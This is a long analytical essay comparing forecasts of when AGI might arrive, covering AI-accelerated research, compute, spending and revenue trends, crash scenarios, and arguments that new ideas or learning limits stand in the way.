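Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. At 9% per point, a 1% gain in efficiency eventually leads to another 0.56%, which leads to another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. AGI would arrive sooner, but the pace of progress would still depend on outside funding. Progress would slow if companies stopped adding staff and chips, and permanently doubling those inputs would eventually save the same number of years as it would without feedback. The claim that funding stops mattering is only convincing above the threshold, where progress accelerates even on a fixed budget.

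Anthropic has published a more direct measure of how much research its models do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share rose very quickly, but even if that 26% of the work had taken no time and the rest had gone at its usual pace, research would have been only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, Claude would have to lead half of the work. Claude may also speed up the work that people lead, but the estimate doesn't count that help.

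Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing little or no improvement in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). If he is right, AI may be taking over routine parts of the research without getting much better at the parts that limit progress.

Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a short burst of growth. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that process need no computing power at all, training would still need half as much as before. They also think that AI could become very good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work, because researchers can easily check whether an algorithm runs faster. Algorithmic efficiency would then improve at an accelerating rate while AGI remained some distance away.

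Forecasters were cautious about AI speeding up its own progress, even when they assumed very capable AI. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to assume that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. Under that assumption, both groups gave a median chance of about 20% that AI progress would accelerate threefold by 2029.

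### The cheap-algorithm view

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) makes the most detailed case that AGI will take few resources to build. He believes that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will never become AGI, and that there is a simpler and much more powerful learning algorithm that no one has discovered yet.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The instructions for building it fit into a fairly small genome, and most of the cortex consists of about 100 million similar units that seem to run the same learning algorithm. People went from life on the savannah to farming, science and rockets without any change to this design, and Byrnes expects that nobody will have to re-engineer AGI for each new job either.

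Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level system, using about a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. One commenter on the post estimated that 3 × 10^23 operations, perhaps what a brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000. At that price, his figure of about 2 × 10^22 operations would cost around $13,000.

Byrnes also expects development to take little labour. He thinks another 0 to 30 person-years of work would take the new method from its first impressive result to superintelligence, AI that is much better than people in essentially every field. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, in which the same step takes millions of person-years, most presumably supplied by AI. Even at a million dollars per person-year, his upper figure comes to $30 million, which is what the four largest technology companies planned to spend on capital projects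 about every 22 minutes in 2026.

An algorithm that needs little compute could still take a long time to find. Byrnes says "probably 5 to 25 years" and stresses that nobody knows. More money might help by funding more people to look, but he notes that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars without yet learning how the cortex works.

Controlling AI through hardware would also be difficult on this view. Governments can monitor language-model development because it needs huge data centres, which few companies can afford. If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known. He expects researchers to use about ten high-end chips, which he thinks would be almost impossible to track. The only other option would be to restrict the research, which consists largely of people publishing papers and code for small models.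 Byrnes considers this hopeless. He recalls that when the United States put export controls on an algorithm, it spread anyway and courts struck down the controls as unconstitutional.

One objection is that someone would already have found such a profitable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare, but points to simple ideas that people missed for a long time, such as putting wheels on suitcases. Such examples show that a simple idea can go unnoticed, but they give little reason to expect that here. Some commenters also doubt that the brain uses an undiscovered algorithm. One notes that several different AI designs perform about as well as the standard one but no better, which suggests that most progress comes from scale. Another replies that the designs may all share the same flaw.

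A long reply beneath the post raises a more serious problem. The commenter expects the first working version of a new method to be inefficient and to need a very large cluster. Somebody with far more chips would therefore have used the method to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter adds that language models can also be explained in about 30 pages, yet it took years of work to make them as good as they are. Byrnes answers this kind of argument by asking what would slow progress on the new method once it worked, and he can't think of a convincing answer.

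The disagreement matters for policy. If the first AGI needs a lot of computing power, the companies with the most chips will probably build it first, and governments will have at least a year in which controls on hardware could work. If the first AGI already needs little computing power, governments will have almost no time to use such controls.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that AGI could be close even if it needs a new method. It uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the wait for the next event will probably be about as long as the time since the last one. If the last breakthrough came *a* years ago, the chance of another within *t* years is t/(t + a). The transformer, the design behind language models, appeared nine years ago, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine.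 For an advance as large as deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in about five years.

This is a weak basis for a forecast, because it depends on which past discoveries count as breakthroughs and because AGI might need several more. But it shows that even if AGI needs a new idea, there could still be a substantial chance of reaching it in the early 2030s. The essay adds that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that companies now have the chips to scale a new method almost immediately. Spending on language models could therefore speed up their replacement, as long as the new method runs well on the same hardware.

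## The case that it takes several years and depends on inputs

If today's budgets are too small to build AGI and nobody finds an algorithm that needs much less compute, when AGI arrives depends on how long companies can keep increasing their spending. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that this makes the years around 2030 unusually important. He thinks AGI will probably either arrive by about then or take much longer.

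Todd starts from how fast the inputs have grown. The computing power used to train leading models had been rising more than fourfold a year, and better algorithms got about three times as much out of it each year. Together, these gave a twelvefold yearly increase in *effective compute*, or a factor of about 250,000 over five years. Todd saw roughly that gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4. GPT-2 could just about stay on topic for a few paragraphs, while GPT-4 beat most school students at university entrance exams. He expected a second increase of that size by about 2028.

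But growth like this needs exponentially more money and people. Todd expected the model at the end of that second increase to cost around $10 billion to train. Another tenfold step would take hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and the one after that trillions. Algorithms get harder to improve as researchers make the easier discoveries, so steady progress needs an ever larger workforce. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and no field can grow that fast for long without running out of suitable people. Todd therefore expected growth in computing power to slow somewhere between 2028 and 2032. Algorithms would then improve more slowly too, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

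AI could prevent the slowdown by earning enough to pay for the next round of training, or by doing enough of the research to make up for the shortage of researchers. If it does neither in time, progress slows sharply. Todd thought the two outcomes were about equally likely, though he said his estimate varied between 30% and 80% from day to day.

One of his figures overstates the slowdown. He wrote that if compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew by 50% a year instead of tripling, a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of two and a half. At those rates, it would take about seven years. His figure is about right if the two combined grow by 50% a year.

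### A high chance now and a long tail

Todd's argument implies a forecast with an unusual shape. To see it, suppose that the difficulty D has a log-uniform prior from 1 to a million times today's cumulative effort. Effort triples every year until the end of 2032, and yearly spending then stays at its 2032 level. These numbers are illustrative and were chosen to come out near Todd's even odds.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Average per year |
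|---|---|---|
| 2027–2032 | 48% | 8.0% |
| 2033–2037 | 11% | 2.1% |
| 2038–2042 | 4% | 0.8% |
| 2043–2062 | 7% | 0.4% |
| After 2062 | 30% | – |

In this example, the hazard rate (the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already) rises from 8% in 2027 to 13% in 2032, then drops below 2% by 2042. It drops even though spending never falls and, by 2033, the field does two-thirds as much work each year as in its entire history up to then. This is because each further tenfold range of difficulty takes ten times as much work to cross.

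So a forecaster can reasonably give AGI close to even odds of arriving within six years and a 30% chance of taking more than 35 years. This also means that funding this decade matters far more than later funding. If spending stops growing at the end of 2029 instead of 2032, the chance of AGI by the end of 2042 falls from 62% to 40%.

### What limits the inputs

Todd's argument depends on the limits arriving around 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, the 2024 report that much of this debate draws on, examined electric power, chip manufacturing, data and delays inside the computation. It concluded that training compute could probably keep growing about fourfold a year until the end of the decade. Two more years of evidence have become available since the report was published.

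*Training compute* has, if anything, grown faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that it has grown fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, half the rate of training compute. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant.

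Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips only by using a larger share of them. In 2025 a single frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a study that Google DeepMind commissioned. If runs keep growing fivefold a year while the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year, and around the start of 2031 one run would need every AI chip in the world. Growth would have to slow before then, since companies also need chips for experiments and customers. The date is sensitive to the growth rate, however. *Slowdown After 2028* compares the chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with those planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026 and finds growth of about 3.55-fold a year. At that rate the share wouldn't reach 100% until 2036.

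The leading developers can still scale somewhat by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of it in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a collection of its findings, so using all of it would give them only three to five times as much. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) predicts that Anthropic and OpenAI will raise their share quickly over the next few years. It argues that further scaling after that would require an economic transformation, which is close to Todd's conclusion.

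*Capital spending* has already passed the level that Todd thought would be difficult. In early 2025 he noted that hundreds of billions of dollars would exceed the largest technology companies' annual profits. By Tom's Hardware's count, the four largest technology companies planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in 2023. But four more years of 77% growth would bring the four companies' total to about $7.1 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of the current US economy. Further growth would depend increasingly on lenders and shareholders.

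Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, mostly because of higher spending. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold growth, which accounts for the whole trend. If budgets stayed flat, training compute would grow by only about 49% a year.

AI needs a lot of electric power, and supplying it takes time. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state, according to Epoch AI. If the trends in *AI in 2030* continue, the largest single training run would need about 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than all but the largest power plants produce. *AI in 2030* also says that anything beyond a few gigawatts might prove impossible to organise by then. Developers can get around part of the problem by splitting a run between several sites, or by building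 solar farms with batteries and gas generators that don't need a grid connection.

Large sites also take longer to build. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a very large one takes one to three years. Investors have to commit their money before they know whether the previous generation of models paid off. The same article gave late 2029 or 2030 as the date for Meta's Hyperion site. Epoch AI's newer dashboard projects that it will reach the equivalent of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, so enough money can apparently shorten these delays by a couple of years. Even so, the pace may be slowing. The record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, Hyperion's 2.5-fold increase over the present record would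 take nine months, but it will take at least fourteen if nothing bigger opens first.

TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, makes nearly all leading AI *chips*. Todd thought that it could comfortably produce five times as many by moving capacity from mobile phones, but that fifty times would be very hard because its total output of silicon wafers had been growing only about 10% a year. He also cited a forecast, as of February 2025, of a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan before 2030, which would probably halt production. Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, so a memory shortage limits chip output however many processors TSMC can make.

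The supply of AI chips was still rising quickly in late 2026. Shipments of Google's AI chips through its partner Broadcom, measured in computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters. Companies are also getting more out of each chip. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying computing power grew 2.6-fold. Demand seems to be growing faster still, and chips that are serving customers can't be used for research.

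A shortage of *data* looks like a less serious constraint than it once did. *AI in 2030* forecasts that frontier models will use up the stock of public human-written text before 2030, but argues that images, video and model-generated text can fill the gap. Such generated text helps most on tasks with checkable answers.

The last input is *revenue*, which has to justify all the spending on the others. *AI in 2030* projected that AI developers' sales, which had been tripling every year, would pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, and they are on course to do so. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) that Anthropic's sales had passed an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July. Axios put OpenAI's annual rate at nearly $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026). Both figures rest on unnamed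 sources. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing at the time, so its sales seem to cover that bill, though not necessarily its total costs.

The companies that build the data centres have more to recover. If their equipment lasts five years, the purchases planned for 2026 alone have to bring in $145 billion a year, before electricity, staff and interest. That is slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Cloud customers and advertising will pay for part of it, but another 77% rise in 2027 would add about $257 billion a year to that. Sales that large have to come from automating a lot of ordinary work. *AI in 2030* estimates that doubling output on half of all remote work tasks would raise GDP by 7–10%, which would easily justify the investment if AI could do it.

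### Erdil's multi-decade timeline

Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, also thought that progress depends on inputs and that their growth would slow, but his median date for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away. He gave it about a 30% chance of happening within ten years. Remote work here means every job people can do from a computer. Automating all of it is close to AGI, but it also requires enough chips to replace everyone who does such work.

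Erdil's main objection to short timelines is that they extrapolate from how much more impressive AI has become in five years. Nobody knows how impressive a system has to be before it can do all remote work, and no benchmark measures that, so this progress doesn't show that little remains. Extrapolating the share of US income that goes to workers would instead put automation a century or more away. Erdil thought revenue was the most reliable guide, because customers pay for work that AI actually does. He chose Nvidia's because the company publishes it every quarter and sells to the whole industry.

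Erdil then set a threshold for Nvidia's revenue, based on the wages of jobs that people could do from home. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, and these jobs account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The US economy is about a quarter of the world's, but other countries have fewer such jobs, so he settled on $20 trillion worldwide. Nvidia's revenue would reach that figure in seven or eight years if it kept growing exponentially, but would take centuries if it kept growing linearly, as it had since early 2023.

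Erdil thought the straight line was too pessimistic and chose a path in between, where the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He used the internet industry as a precedent. Its revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but has doubled at most twice since then, after adjusting for inflation.

Nvidia's results since then fit the faster paths better. Its revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, 106% more than a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026). That is $385 billion a year, and this annualised figure had been rising by almost $50 billion a quarter, compared with $20 billion in Erdil's straight line. Reaching $20 trillion would take another 5.7 doublings. If the next one takes a year and growth then slows as Erdil assumed,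 automation arrives in about 16 years. If the slowdown starts with the next doubling, it takes about 22. His method still gives a date in the 2040s, mostly because of the slowdown he assumed rather than the recent data.

Nvidia's revenue is also an awkward measure because it tracks spending on AI rather than AI's output. A bubble would raise it even if AI automated nothing.

Erdil also reached his 20-year estimate by counting chips. He assumed that AI would at first need about as much computation as the people it replaced. He estimated that a human brain performs 10^15 operations per second, which comes to about 10^25 for everyone in the world. Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform 4 × 10^21 at the end of 2024. He calculated that with 20 more years of falling prices and $10 trillion of spending a year, the total would reach 10^26, ten times the capacity of all human brains.

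By May 2026 the world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, or 2 × 10^22 operations per second. Matching all human brains would take a 500-fold increase. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, it will get there in early 2033. If spending stays flat and only the chips improve, it will take until about 2041. On Erdil's threshold, nearly all the difference between a short and a long timeline comes from whether investment keeps growing.

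### Where Todd and Erdil part

Todd and Erdil disagree about what happens when outside inputs stop growing quickly. Todd thinks AI good enough to contribute to AI research could keep progress going by itself, and he prefers to forecast that milestone rather than human-level ability at all work. Erdil thinks only broad automation of the economy could keep progress going, because AI research also needs experiments and data from the real world, and an AI researcher in a data centre can't supply more of either.

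This determines which trend they extrapolate. If automating research is enough, the relevant trend is performance on coding and research tasks, which has been improving very fast. If the whole economy has to be automated first, that performance is weak evidence about the date, and revenue is more informative.

Erdil argues that a researcher's job is messier than writing code and reading results, so it may be no easier to automate than other remote work. He also argues that many of the most important new algorithms only show their value at large scale, so nobody can find them without a lot of computing power. He called these arguments "not very strong" and gave a 10% chance that, at some point in the following decade, algorithms would improve ten times faster for at least a few months without much growth in chips. *AI in 2030* also assumes that better algorithms depend on more computing power,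 but says it is hard to rule out rapid automation of AI research.

The next few years should test this premise directly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicted in 2025 that substantial automation of AI research would begin once time horizons reached tens of hours, and the best models are now close to that. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI's contribution to its own progress is growing but not yet self-sustaining, which is so far compatible with both views.

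### What a crash in 2027 would do

Suppose investors lose confidence and AI spending halves in 2027 instead of tripling. How much this delays AGI depends mostly on what happens afterwards. The table starts from the end of 2026 and treats all spending as effort.

| Spending from 2027 | AGI needs 10 times today's effort | AGI needs 1,000 times today's effort |
|---|---|---|
| No crash, spending triples every year | Early 2029 | Spring 2033 |
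| Halves, then returns to its old path in 2028 | 7 weeks later | 13 hours later |
| Halves, then triples every year from the lower level | 19 months later | 20 months later |
| Halves, then grows 20% a year | 8 years later (2037) | 29 years later (2062) |

One bad year for funding barely delays AGI if investors come back in full, because the work missed in 2027 is tiny compared with what the field would do in 2029, let alone 2033. If the boom restarts from a lower base, the delay is a little over a year and a half at either difficulty. Funding decides the date only if a crash ends the boom, which would delay AGI by a decade or a generation.

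The table is probably too pessimistic about 2027 itself, because companies would keep the chips they already own when spending falls. If the stock of chips has been growing 2.5-fold a year, then 60% of it is less than a year old. If companies then spent half as much on chips that were 49% better value, the stock would still grow by about 45%. Researchers would have more computing power than before the crash, though much less than they had planned for.

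A commenter in the forum discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* makes a similarly mild estimate. Models in 2031 might use 200 to 400 times as much compute as those deployed when the comment was written, and a bursting bubble might cut that by up to a factor of three. A cut that large equals one year's growth while compute is tripling yearly, but takes six years to make up once growth has slowed to 20% a year.

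In the gradual slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues model, a growing number of researchers barely makes up for slower growth in compute. Even when they count researchers as a separate input, halving the growth rate of compute cuts the time horizon's growth rate by about 45%. If extra compute also brings diminishing returns, for which they find weak evidence, systems that succeed at week-long tasks half the time would arrive seven years late instead of two. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* is more optimistic, predicting that companies will make up for part of any compute shortage by investing more in algorithms.

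A crash could also change what the money pays for. *Finance and AI Timelines*, a 2025 forum essay, argues that investors in a falling market would demand profits, and that companies would move staff and chips from the AGI race into products such as customer-service chatbots. An AI that does AI research earns little until it leads to AGI, so that work would lose resources first. In the table's terms, effort towards AGI could fall by more than half when total spending halves.

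The essay said this could happen within 12 to 18 months. It also questioned the forecast in *AI 2027* that data-centre investment would reach half a trillion dollars a year by 2026. Four companies' plans have since exceeded that figure. The essay's account of what investors would do in a crash may still be right, but AI companies now have far larger sales to fall back on. One reply to the essay points out that Google was near the front of the field while funding its research from its profits. The commenter expects such companies to take over the start-ups' role in a crash, and expects the United States and China to fund the work with state money if private firms no longer could, since neither would want to lose the race.

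## The case that it is out of reach

McCarthy's view that AI lacks fundamental ideas still has many supporters, and people often confuse it with the much stronger claim that AGI is impossible. If ideas are missing, money can at least pay for more people to look for them, though it may not speed up the search much. Money won't help if AGI is impossible or would take more computation than anyone will ever have.

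### A chain of missing ideas

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), set out a detailed version of the missing-ideas view in 2023. He expects people to build the first AGI by combining a number of significant ideas about intelligence, such as gradient descent, which improves a neural network through many small adjustments that reduce its errors. Many of these ideas depend on earlier ones, so researchers have to find them in sequence. He sets a high threshold for AGI, which he takes to mean a system that could change the world as profoundly as humanity has, by working out how to work things out.

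He guessed that AGI had a 3–10% chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years and a further 40–45% chance over the following 45 years or so, with a median around 2075. He was also unsure of the underlying claim, because he thought the field might already have all the ideas it needed.

To turn the view into a forecast, he suggested starting from a mixture of Erlang distributions. An *Erlang distribution* describes the waiting time for n discoveries that people make one after another, when each has the same chance per year however long the search for it has lasted. If the field makes λ discoveries a year on average, the average wait is n/λ years. The chance that all n arrive within t years is

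P = 1 − e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(n−1)/(n−1)!]

The part after the minus sign is the chance that the field has made fewer than n discoveries by time t. Suppose it makes one every ten years on average and AGI needs three. Over 30 years, λt is 3, so the sum in brackets is 1 + 3 + 4.5 = 8.5. Multiplying by e^(−3), or about 0.05, gives 0.42, which leaves a 58% chance of AGI within 30 years.

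Nobody knows n, so a forecaster assigns a probability to each possible value and averages the results. In the table, the rate stays at one discovery per decade, and the last row shows this average (the mixture) when 3, 6 and 12 discoveries are equally likely.

| Discoveries needed | Within 15 years | Within 30 years | Within 60 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
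| 3 | 19% | 58% | 94% | Over 99% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 8% | 55% | 93% |
| 12 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 2% | 30% |
| 3, 6 or 12 | 7% | 22% | 50% | 74% |

The last row comes close to Benson-Tilsen's own figures, although he didn't publish any weights. In the forecast based on Todd's argument, the chance of AGI fell from an average of 8% a year until the end of 2032 to less than 1% a year a decade later. Here it averages only 0.4% a year for the first 15 years, because researchers are unlikely to complete a chain of discoveries that quickly, and then rises to an average of about 1% a year for the next 45.

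Extra researchers can raise λ in this model, but they can't reduce n. If doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 23%, as assumed earlier, it cuts the average wait for six discoveries from 60 years to 49. Benson-Tilsen might expect a smaller gain, since he thinks that more people can barely speed up sequential progress and that many new AI researchers are refining existing ideas. Buying more chips might not shorten the wait at all.

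Benson-Tilsen also gives this answer to the researcher Carl Shulman, who argues that the chance of AGI per year is unusually high now because computing power is growing much faster than it did for most of AI's history. The log-uniform prior leads to the same conclusion. Benson-Tilsen accepts the reasoning only if all the necessary inputs are growing that fast. He thinks one of them is original thought about the nature of intelligence, and that its supply is growing slowly. Total effort R could then rise a thousandfold while the supply of original thought only doubled.

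He also rejects the idea that AGI must be close because nobody can name what is blocking it. Somebody has to design a bridge for it to carry traffic; it isn't enough that nothing stops it from doing so. He concedes that people sometimes succeed without understanding what they are doing, as animal breeders do because they select from genomes that evolution has already refined. He thinks AI developers have no comparable store of ready-made solutions. A supporter of scaling could reply that the written record of human thought is such a store, and that language models learn from it.

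Benson-Tilsen doubts that language models learn enough to become generally intelligent. In his view, a model's concepts come mostly from its data and stay fixed, so it can combine them in new ways but can't rework them when a situation requires a new one. He thinks we can't assume that a model that writes sensibly about an abstract branch of mathematics would recognise the same structure in an unfamiliar setting, as we safely could with a person. He adds that when a model does something impressive, we should take it partly as evidence that the task required less general intelligence than we had believed. That is reasonable for any one task, but someone who draws this conclusion every time will never find evidence against his view.

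### What LeCun, Marcus and the AAAI survey claim

In early 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models) would not produce human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He still held this view in September 2026, when he called LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*.

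According to *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, LeCun thinks the first AGI may well come from deep learning, though not from a language model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the field, wants a larger change, with researchers combining insights from deep learning with something else. In September 2026 he disputed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*. But someone could agree with him about Astra and still expect AGI the following year.

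The most cited evidence that other researchers share these doubts is a survey in the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). The survey found that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Some press coverage, such as Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, reported that the question was about scaling up large language models, but "current AI approaches" covers much more than those.

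The question also did not cover whether AGI was possible or when it would arrive. A researcher who expected one new algorithm to produce AGI within two years could have given the same answer as one who thought AGI would take centuries. The result therefore supports the claim that ideas are missing, but it doesn't show how many.

The Decoder reports that 475 people took part in the survey, 67% of them from academia and 53% from North America. The 76% may come from a smaller group, because respondents chose which themes to answer. Only 31%, or about 147 people, answered the questions on robots and other AI systems with bodies. Even with a group that small, the sampling error would be only about seven percentage points. Who responded is a bigger concern, because people with strong opinions about scaling may have been more likely to answer, and academics may think differently from researchers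 at the companies doing the scaling.

In the Cybernews poll, only about half of the researchers thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. The two polls asked different questions of different people, so the results don't necessarily show a shift in opinion. Someone could think that scaling alone will fail and still expect a series of modest improvements to be enough.

Investors are spending heavily on scale even though necessary ideas may be missing. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to the report, criticised these investments because companies had made no comparable effort to understand their systems, according to TechSpot. One explanation for the spending, from *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025), is that promises about a distant and loosely defined future are nearly impossible to check today, so they can keep attracting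 money for years. AI companies' sales, which are easier to check, give investors another reason to spend.

### How long a new paradigm might take

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI and asks how large a change AGI would need. He compares AI methods to an evolutionary tree. He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too. If LeCun is right, AGI and today's chatbots share a fairly recent ancestor, and researchers would have to replace only what they have added since then.

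The chances we took from Lindy's Law earlier, such as 50% within nine years, are for a single advance as important as the transformer. The rule follows if advances arrive at a constant rate that nobody knows, with a particular starting belief about that rate. On the same assumptions, the chance of n advances within t years is

P = [t/(t + a)]^n

where a is again the time since the last advance, which is nine years for the transformer. If AGI needs three such advances, the chance of getting them all is 13% within nine years and 46% within thirty. If it needs six, the chances are under 2% and about 21%.

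This formula is also a mixture of Erlang distributions, but the rate is uncertain instead of the number of discoveries. Alexander and Benson-Tilsen can therefore use the same kind of model and still disagree by decades, depending on whether they think AGI needs one more idea or several.

The past doesn't settle how often such ideas arrive. Alexander lists six landmarks on the way to modern language models:

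- neural networks in the 1950s
- the multi-layer perceptron, a network with several layers, in 1967
- modern deep learning in 2010
- the transformer in 2017
- training from human feedback, which led to chatbots, in 2022
- models that reason step by step before answering, in 2024

A new landmark came every 14 years on average from 1967 to 2024, and every 4.7 years from 2010 to 2024. Six more would take about 86 years at the slower rate and 28 at the faster one. Discoveries may really be coming faster, since far more people now work on AI. But people may also be overrating some advances because they are recent. Few would rank training from human feedback, for example, alongside the invention of neural networks.

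Alexander considers the objection that later ideas are harder to find. He replies that fields usually gain enough researchers over time to roughly offset this, and that AI has gained them unusually fast. He expects AI systems to speed up the search for ideas further once they can contribute to it.

He also argues that companies have little reason to look for a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale. If the models stopped improving, he expects that companies would spend a few confused months testing the proposals they already had before finding one that worked and continuing from the same point. He therefore thinks extrapolating the progress of language models is the best forecast even if language models never become AGI.

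This only works if one of those proposals is good enough. Benson-Tilsen warns that people often say AGI just needs one more ingredient, such as memory, and assume that the first working version of that ingredient will have its full power. One of his examples is self-play. DeepMind's AlphaZero became extremely strong at board games by playing against itself, but children's play is much richer, and nobody has reproduced it. A company might have a proposal for each missing ingredient and find that all of them are too weak.

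### Which missing ideas recent results have supplied

Critics of language models have often pointed to specific weaknesses, and progress on these has been uneven. One is difficulty with unfamiliar problems. The steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 is evidence against the view that systems descended from today's models cannot solve new kinds of puzzle, and the FrontierMath results are evidence that they can do more than repeat familiar mathematics.

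Another supposed gap is in planning tasks with many steps. Longer time horizons are evidence against this gap, but they don't show that models can plan reliably, since the usual measure requires success only half the time.

Data efficiency is still a problem. People can often learn a new skill from a handful of examples, while AI systems tend to need vast numbers. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which beat professional players at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, first learned from 971,000 human games. At ten minutes each, that is about 18 years of continuous play. Language models also train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Models have achieved high scores since 2025 despite this weakness, but it could still matter a great deal in jobs where examples are scarce.

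Continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends, is harder to judge. A harness can save notes for a model and return them later, and this kind of engineering seems to have helped on ARC-AGI-3. Benson-Tilsen would presumably answer that notes are no substitute for new concepts. An experiment could distinguish note-keeping from forming new concepts by giving a model months of work in an unfamiliar field and checking whether its later mistakes differed from its early ones.

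It is also unclear whether recent progress counts as scaling. If step-by-step reasoning was a new idea, as Alexander's list implies, then the AAAI respondents may have been right that earlier methods would not have been enough, and the field has since found one of the missing ideas. If it was a refinement of earlier methods, the same progress is evidence against their view. Some of the best examples for the missing-ideas view clearly no longer hold, but the remaining problems could still require new ideas.

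### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five co-authors say they have proved that learning from data cannot produce human-like or human-level AI in any practical amount of time. This would apply to every learning method, including those not yet invented.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. She can draw error-free examples from a distribution 𝒟, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it. To keep the mathematics manageable, they assume a finite set B of possible behaviours. For each situation s, a smaller set B_s contains the behaviours a person might show.

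Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the chance that the program behaves like a person in a new situation. The fraction on the right is the chance of doing so by picking a behaviour at random, n is the size of the situation's description, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat guessing. If five of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and a program that succeeds 6% of the time has a margin of one percentage point. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia's method may fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than that.

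The proof shows that a fast method for this task would also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. That problem starts with examples labeled 0 or 1 and a guarantee that either a short, fast program can predict every label or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin flip. The goal is to determine which is true. A 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that this problem is intractable in general.

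The argument then runs as follows.

1. Assume that Ingenia has a fast learning method that works for any distribution of examples.
2. Give it the examples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, treating each example as a situation and its label as the behaviour.
3. If a perfect short program exists, the method will find a program that beats guessing, perhaps after several attempts. If none exists, it can't.
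4. Test the program it finds on new examples. A program that is right 51% of the time stands out clearly from a coin flip after about 40,000 of them.
5. The method has now solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that problem is intractable, no such method exists.

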